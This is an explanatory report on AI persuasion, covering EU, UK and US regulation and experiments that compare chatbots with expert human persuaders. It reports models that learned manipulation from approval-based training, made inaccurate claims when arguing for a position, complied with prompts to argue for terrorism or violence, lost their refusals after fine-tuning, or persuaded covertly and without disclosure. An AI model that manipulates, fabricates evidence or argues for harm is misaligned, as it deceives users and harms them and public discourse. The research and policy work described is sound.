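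A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also applies only when a system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

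The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that persuasion that is open about its aims and gives accurate information remains legal. They also say the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate during training, for instance because manipulation earned it better ratings from people. Barnes had described this mechanism, although the guidelines' reasoning does not depend on her post.

### Where the European wording came from

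The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, lobbied openly on the act. It published a position paper in August 2021, and its researcher Risto Uuk published *Manipulation and the AI Act* in January 2022. The institute considered the proposed ban too narrow, partly because it covered harm to individuals but not to society. Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who had studied confined AI, co-wrote an academic paper in 2022 with Matija Franklin and others. They wanted the law to recognise lost time as a harm, along with damage to a person's right to form opinions free of manipulation.

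The final ban is wider than the proposal, as these writers wanted, but BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, also called for a broader ban and wanted it to cover economic harm. The law does not list the loss of time or of unmanipulated opinion among the harms, and it mentions groups of people but not society.

The AI Act's wording suggests that its bans draw on consumer law. A 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices defines distorting consumers' behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, thereby causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Legislators copied this test into the act almost word for word, and the preamble says that the bans complement the directive. The Commission may also have taken the word "subliminal" from European rules that had forbidden subliminal advertising on television since 1989, but this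 is a guess.

Concern about persuasion also came from privacy law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, published an opinion on online manipulation and personal data in March 2018, in the week the Cambridge Analytica story broke. On 13 February 2019 the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, adopted a declaration on the "manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes". It warned that personalised persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. OpenAI announced GPT-2 the next day, so the declaration cannot have been a response to the publicity about that model.

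In its 2019 ethical guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI told developers not to deceive or manipulate people without justification. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funded Yudkowsky's institute, was one of the group's 52 members. His membership is a documented link between European policy and the rationalists and effective altruists, but it doesn't show that he suggested the passage. The lawyers and ethicists in the group would have been familiar with the idea.

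### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to add such rules, and the final law includes them, though ChatGPT's release halfway through the negotiations would have made them hard to leave out. The Commission then had independent experts draft a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

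The code, published on 10 July 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, and it particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. This is much closer to what Kokotajlo and Barnes described than Article 5 is, because it includes harm to democratic processes and developers must consider it before anyone has been hurt.

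OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI accepted a duty to assess manipulation under EU rules, three months after it removed persuasion from its own framework. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies to assess serious risks even if they do not sign, and it gave the European Commission power to enforce that requirement from August 2026.

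The code may also explain why Google changed course. Two months after the code appeared, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, using the code's exact term. The framework now also refers to "high-impact capabilities", a term the AI Act defines. In its announcement, Google credited its own research and its work with outside experts. The case for the code's influence rests on timing and wording, though both fit it well.

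Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the drafting of the code's rules on serious risks, had signed the pause letter and has worked closely with AI safety groups. The first draft, from November 2024, already included persuasion and manipulation. But nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the process, and the published drafts do not show who proposed including them.

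### Research for governments

Britain chose to study AI persuasion before regulating it. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's research agenda includes a programme on human influence, which studies how AI systems might persuade, deceive or manipulate people. Its staff worked with university researchers on the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The institute can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it can't stop a company from releasing a persuasive model.

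The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, gives governments a shared summary of the evidence. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the second edition, published that February, as a 220-page document with contributions from 100 experts that covers manipulation among many other risks. The report found that AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. It said that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not widely, and that such use might grow as models improved. These findings are consistent with both Barnes's view and that of the misinformation researchers who thought fears were overblown. AI has now beaten champion debaters, so the report's comparison with human writing is already out of date.

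The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Speaking for himself, Bengio told Transformer that people were paying too little attention to how politicians might use AI to increase their hold on power. He was speaking of AI in general, but Barnes had treated a similar outcome as one of the worst that persuasive AI could cause.

### Laws on companion chatbots

American legislators came to the subject through children. After families blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer service bots and some video game characters. Operators must:

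- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled
- have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 also requires regular reminders and a procedure for users who mention suicide.

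These laws require the disclosure Harari demanded, but only for one kind of product, and they barely address persuasion. Barnes's companion could remind its user every three hours that it is an AI and still promote its owner's politics. An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to addressing persuasion by requiring reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

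A second California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Barnes had expected training on approval to produce almost exactly this failure. The governor vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying AB 1064 might amount to a complete ban on minors using such products. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, and its supporters cited families' experiences.

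### Did the communities put persuasion on the agenda?

In the autumn of 2023 Politico ran the best-known reporting on the communities' political influence. In September Laurie Clarke described how people and groups with ties to effective altruism had helped to turn Rishi Sunak's government towards extreme risks from AI. In October Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI specialists, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this drew attention to speculative dangers and might lead to licensing rules that favoured the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to promote a funder's agenda. In December Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Congress, through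 a scientific society.

Policies that people close to the communities helped write are one sign of whether the money and the jobs led to action on persuasion. Bordelon reported that RAND helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND said its funders did not influence its advice. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model mentions weapons, cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception, but not persuasion of the public. Another part of the order did, however, ask for guidance on labelling synthetic content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

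California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its sponsors included AI safety organisations. It too defines these risks in terms of weapons, crimes that an AI commits with little human oversight, and loss of control. Rationalists and effective altruists used their most easily traced influence on American policy mostly to address dangers other than persuasion.

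The link is closer in Britain. In September 2023 the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the group led by Barnes that later became METR. Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Barnes and Christiano had both written about AI persuasion or debated it on LessWrong. But ARC Evals was known for testing whether models could act and copy themselves without human help, and the institute's persuasion programme drew heavily on political psychologists and cognitive scientists. The communities' role in shaping the institute is documented, but it is an inference that the institute studies persuasion because of them.

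The communities clearly influenced the form of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which acknowledged other organisations' work on Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to a post by Barnes's group. They may also have influenced its persuasion category. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and the description of the critical level could have come from a LessWrong discussion. However, no public record shows that he or Barnes proposed the category, and OpenAI had been worried about machine-written propaganda since GPT-2. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to leave persuasion out of its scaling policy is evidence against a simple account of the communities' influence, because Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to effective altruism. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried also invested in the company.

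## Experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, before it put off setting a persuasion threshold that October, Anthropic ran one of the few direct comparisons between language models and human writers. Its researchers asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument for it, and asked again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, worked about as well as arguments by people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that each generation of models persuades better than the last.

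Researchers could not tell from a tie with ordinary writers how a model would do against experts or in conversation. Over the next two years, they tested both.

### Debates and quizzes

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute online debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

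Without those details, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent. With them, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that when the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was ahead in

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64 per cent

of cases. People who received the same details gained nothing measurable from them.

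This seemed to support the fear of profiling, though the margin of error was wide (26 to 161 per cent). GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left it little room for evidence.

Liu and colleagues' first experiment involved 1,242 people, some of whom took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner in a chat window argued for one of two possible answers to each question. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers chose the answer promoted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer promoted by a human 59.9 per cent of the time. When the promoted answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent.

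Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people stopped trusting the AI once they had found it unreliable. This is mildly reassuring about an adviser whose mistakes soon come to light. It is less reassuring about Barnes's assistant, which gains the user's trust by answering questions they can check, then relies on that trust when they can't check its answers.

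### Why the early studies disagreed

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with people, including the two above. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from about −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no detectable difference.

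The individual results varied much more than chance would explain. The studies used different models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and some showed people a single written message while others let them talk to the model. Some measured support for a policy, while others asked people how effective a message seemed, which is a poor measure of whether it changed their minds. The model, the format and the subject did not significantly explain the differences on their own, but together they explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. In that combined analysis, conversation was more persuasive than single messages. Hölbling and colleagues warn that fitting so many factors to so few results can produce a good fit by accident. The same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

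An older review by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found AI and people about equally persuasive across 121 experiments, except that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Both reviews cover earlier AI systems. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies on 22 May 2025, before any of the larger experiments came out.

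### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In British experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared AI systems with one another to find out what makes some more persuasive than others. The experiments had no human persuaders. Across three studies, 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear benefit from interaction in smaller American experiments, but the British studies were large enough to detect a difference of this size.

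Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. The training that developers add afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones they tested would be only 3.2 points more persuasive than those models.

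The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This was a small working version of the machine Dai had worried about in 2018, which would choose the most convincing of many arguments. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely downloadable models achieved on their own, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

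Personal information helped very little. The researchers tried three ways of using it, including telling the model what the participant thought and why, and training it on people's demographic and political details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method in any study gained more than one point. Argyle and colleagues had not found tailored messages clearly better than generic ones either. Salvi and colleagues' result suggests that personal information does help, but it came from a much smaller experiment with a model that could write only a sentence or two at a time.

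The instructions given to the models mattered more. Researchers told some models to tell stories and others to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out people's own experiences and listens. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

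Many of these factual claims were wrong. Fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed by 26.1. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

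False claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), Rand suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

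### Voters in three countries

On the same day, Rand, Hause Lin and others published a companion study in *Nature* about real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Similar experiments followed with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' elections in 2025.

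In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move in the presidential race because most had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. When the same team tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects again reached double figures.

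Rand also gave figures for voting intentions, which are easier to interpret than points on a scale. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes him as saying that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed theirs. About a third of the American effect on opinions remained after a month.

The Nature study supports the finding about information more directly, because its chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Arguments about policy also worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-wing ones, even though, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, all of them had instructions to stay factual.

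### Against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled humans, which neither of the December papers had done. It reported four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added a follow-up survey.

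In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal and then talked by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human persuader or one of several leading models. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a model. They told the models to lead with information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

To find skilled opponents, the researchers first ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, let them choose the issues, and paid them to research these for about eight hours each. The best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

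| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
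| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments, because a few very persuasive people could be missed in an average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9. AI was ahead on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal.

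### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

The second experiment tested ways to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

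The coached debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance. AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment, and it led by 4.1 after they were coached. The table's figure of 4.6 comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.

The other half of the experiment limited the AI's speed and message length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers now made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each message and write about 55 words.

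The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. It still matched some of the best-prepared debaters in the world, but it was no more persuasive word for word. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the lead.

Participants rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. They also found it more human. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no significant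 difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or someone who hears 37 claims may be more likely to hear the one that matters to them. In that case, making many claims could have much of the effect that others expected from profiling, without any information about the listener.

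The rules of the experiment may have exaggerated the AI's lead. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not begin typing until the other person had replied. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers, which might close part of the gap if the AI's advantage comes mostly from how much it writes.

As in the earlier work, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People did respond to evidence, as Mercier would expect, but they showed little ability to check it as it arrived, which is a problem for his account of human vigilance. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate,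 so the accuracy of what people hear depends mainly on who builds and instructs the system.

### Canvassers and real money

Competitive debaters practise persuading judges, so their skill might not carry over to ordinary people. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. AI beat them by 5.9 points. The canvassers did worse than the debaters, perhaps because typing about policy is further from their usual work.

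The fourth experiment gave the human persuaders a familiar task, raising money for charity. It used 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. This answers the objection that chatbots change only what people say in surveys, though it is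 easy to agree to give away part of a £1 windfall.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they donated.

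The human persuaders were all strangers who communicated by text. A friend, or a politician speaking to a crowd, might be more persuasive, but nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment face to face.

### Which warnings the results support

AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversation, so Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion came true in its weaker sense. He was also right that this would happen before AI overtook people at everything else.

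The results best fit the warning from Brundage and colleagues that software could do in bulk what takes a person time. In these experiments, the AI's lead over an expert came mostly from producing more. That lead would be much larger in a campaign, because a model can hold millions of conversations at once while a debater can hold only a few. But Brundage and colleagues had also expected much of the danger to come from tailoring each message to its target, and tailoring added less than half a point.

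Kokotajlo was right that persuasion would improve before AGI and that software could learn from records of earlier successes, but he wrongly doubted that chatbots would matter much. The approach that worked was closer to a very well-read person who keeps giving reasons than to the elaborate, week-long strategy he had imagined.

Barnes had warned that companies might make their systems more persuasive without intending to. The two versions of GPT-4o are a possible example. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI did not disclose enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether users' approval contributed to the change. Her larger concern was trust that builds up over months, which can't be tested in 15-minute conversations with a chatbot and would require field trials lasting weeks.

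These experiments give the least support to Yudkowsky's claim about the gatekeeper. A shift of 13 points, most of which disappears within a year, falls far short of making someone do what he has resolved not to do. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that a shortage of words would handicap even a very clever machine, and the slowed AI, with its words limited, did lose its advantage over people. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a confined model, which would make it somewhat less useful, but they would be only a partial defence because the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points.

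The researchers tested strategies suggested by human theories of persuasion, so a much more capable future system might still discover psychological methods that people don't know about. The early writers often inferred that such methods exist from the idea of superior intelligence, but AI overtook the experts without using them.

### Whether models will attempt harmful persuasion

The experiments on opinions used ordinary political questions and a charity. A terrorist recruiter would also need a model that complied with harmful requests. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether models would comply in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told leading models to persuade a user of 600 claims, from the superiority of cake over pie to the merits of kidnapping people for ransom. Another model played the user,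 and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) counts an attempt to persuade whether or not it succeeds. The test used no human targets, so it measures willingness to persuade and can't show whether anyone would have been convinced. Leaving people out avoids the ethical problem of exposing them to terrorist propaganda. Willingness is also worth measuring on the most extreme subjects, because a recruiter who fails with nearly everyone can still do great harm.

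Many models complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the simulated user into joining the Islamic State group, and GPT-4o mini argued for attacking strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of the time on such topics, but almost never after the researchers had trained it on harmful examples.

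The companies responded when FAR.AI told them. Kowal and colleagues found that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to argue for extreme positions less often, by more than 50 percentage points. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost no extreme requests, but Google's improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, which complied with nearly all of them.

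Refusals also protect people only from models that a company controls. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and made it as persuasive as GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing.

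## Persuasion outside the laboratory and the renewed argument, 2024 to 2026

In the contests with champion debaters, everyone who talked to an AI had agreed to the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how a chatbot affects people who have not agreed to one. The eight-week experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

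The first group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's initial view of a particular economic policy whenever it came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, so the difference between these two groups measures the effect of covert persuasion. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation openly intended to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. These points are shares of people, whereas the points in earlier experiments were positions on a 0-to-100 scale.

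If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison between two of them would then have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the covert effect could be zero but is very unlikely to be even half as large as the open one.

An average of 0.034 could arise if only one user in ten raised the policy and those users moved by 0.34, or if everyone raised it and hardly anyone moved. Either way, the chatbot would be of little use to a lobbyist trying to change opinion on that policy. But in the first case, a chatbot could have much more influence on subjects that people bring up every day, such as their health or their marriage.

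Kalla, a political scientist at Yale who has also run survey experiments, concludes that they probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited people online, had them talk to a persuasive chatbot for up to 500 seconds, and recorded their opinions immediately afterwards.

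The field experiment comes close to testing the assistant that Barnes described in 2021, which earns trust on everyday matters and then uses it. Eight weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with the years someone might spend using one product. A one-point shift would matter if a company could repeat it across a whole electorate. Among 50 million voters, it would be 500,000 people, provided that the estimate holds and nobody leaks the instructions.

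### Getting voters to answer

A political campaign usually doesn't own a chatbot that voters already use, so it has to contact them and hope for a reply. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of successful AI persuasion two weeks after the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and found none. He argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible. He posted the essay the next day on LessWrong, the forum that had done most to spread the warnings, and it was one of the more detailed cases against them.

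Some campaigns had used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. Tadepalli reports that 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted by one campaign replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed for at least an hour. At these rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters gets 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or more. If one in ten of those long conversations changes a voter's mind, the campaign has persuaded 17 to 34 voters.

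Tadepalli took both rates from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but they don't describe the same campaign. The reply rate comes from Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose team sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations. The figure for hour-long conversations comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political. His firm runs these chatbots for many campaigns and has an interest in making them sound engaging.

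Other reports also show a low reply rate. Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. In a Wisconsin court race, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Santalucia gave a much higher rate, 5 to 10 per cent, in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But the totals he quoted there, 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, come to about 1 per cent. The higher rate may include people who replied only to opt out.

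Requiring an hour of conversation is also needlessly strict. In the election experiments by Rand and his colleagues, the American conversations lasted about six minutes, and roughly one person in 25 changed their voting intention. If all 1,700 people who reply were as persuadable as those volunteers, the campaign would win over 68 of them. That is two to four times the earlier estimate, but still fewer than one in a thousand of the voters it texted.

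Campaigns also get information about voters from these conversations. One company's software scores each voter from 0 to 100 for how strongly they support the candidate, and Parsi's campaign received the full text of every chat. Santalucia described watching a woman tell the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. This is a salesman's anecdote, but it suggests that a few people will confide in a campaign's software much as Weizenbaum's secretary did in ELIZA, except that a political organisation now reads what they say.

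### The midterms

Campaigns and their supporters also spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, who lost badly. Tadepalli treats this as further evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work in practice.

The advertisements have little in common with the AI that beat the debaters. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which a Michigan Senate candidate and his allies, in bronze armour, hide inside a Trojan horse with a banner saying it is definitely not communist. AI generated the images, but the message was an ordinary attack that any consultant might have thought of. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking the AI advertisements he saw were clearly fake, but couldn't recall what was in them. Such advertisements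 show that cheap video isn't necessarily convincing, but they don't test what happens when a voter argues with a well-informed AI.

An election also has no control group. Many voters were unhappy with President Trump's economic policies, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements.

Tadepalli tries to get round this problem with opinion polls. If late messages had changed minds, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Pew Research Center found a gap of the same size across 27 races for governor and senator in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), but considered it far too early to explain. A week later, Strength In Numbers attributed most of the error to pollsters' models of who would turn out, in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026).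 On this account, pollsters reached a fair sample of the public but misjudged which of those people would vote, which has nothing to do with persuasion. Besides, the final polls would already have counted anyone whom an advertisement had won over in September, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect.

The midterms rule out a very large effect from the tools that campaigns used. They are weaker evidence about what better tools could do. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still very much experimenting.

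### Foreign operations and one that worked

Tadepalli's best real-world evidence concerns foreign influence operations, whose operators have money, few scruples and access to the same models. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on operations that had used its products. It rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a government response or violence). None of the five operations scored above 2. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting no replies from other people.

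The pattern continued in 2026. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles. A Russian operation aimed more than 150,000 posts at American, Israeli and French elections at once, using more than 50 fake accounts boosted by over 1,000 automated ones. This fits Buchanan and colleagues' 2021 conclusion that a propagandist who can write as much as he likes still needs an audience.

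But investigators can report only the operations they catch, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference in the midterms might become known much later. In addition, the Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, so it would miss an operation that quietly persuaded a few officials.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts comment on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling users that they were arguing with software. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to anyone who changes their view. In the 478 cases left after the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, the AI comments earned a delta 9 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on the AI's instructions, compared with about 3 per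 cent for human comments.

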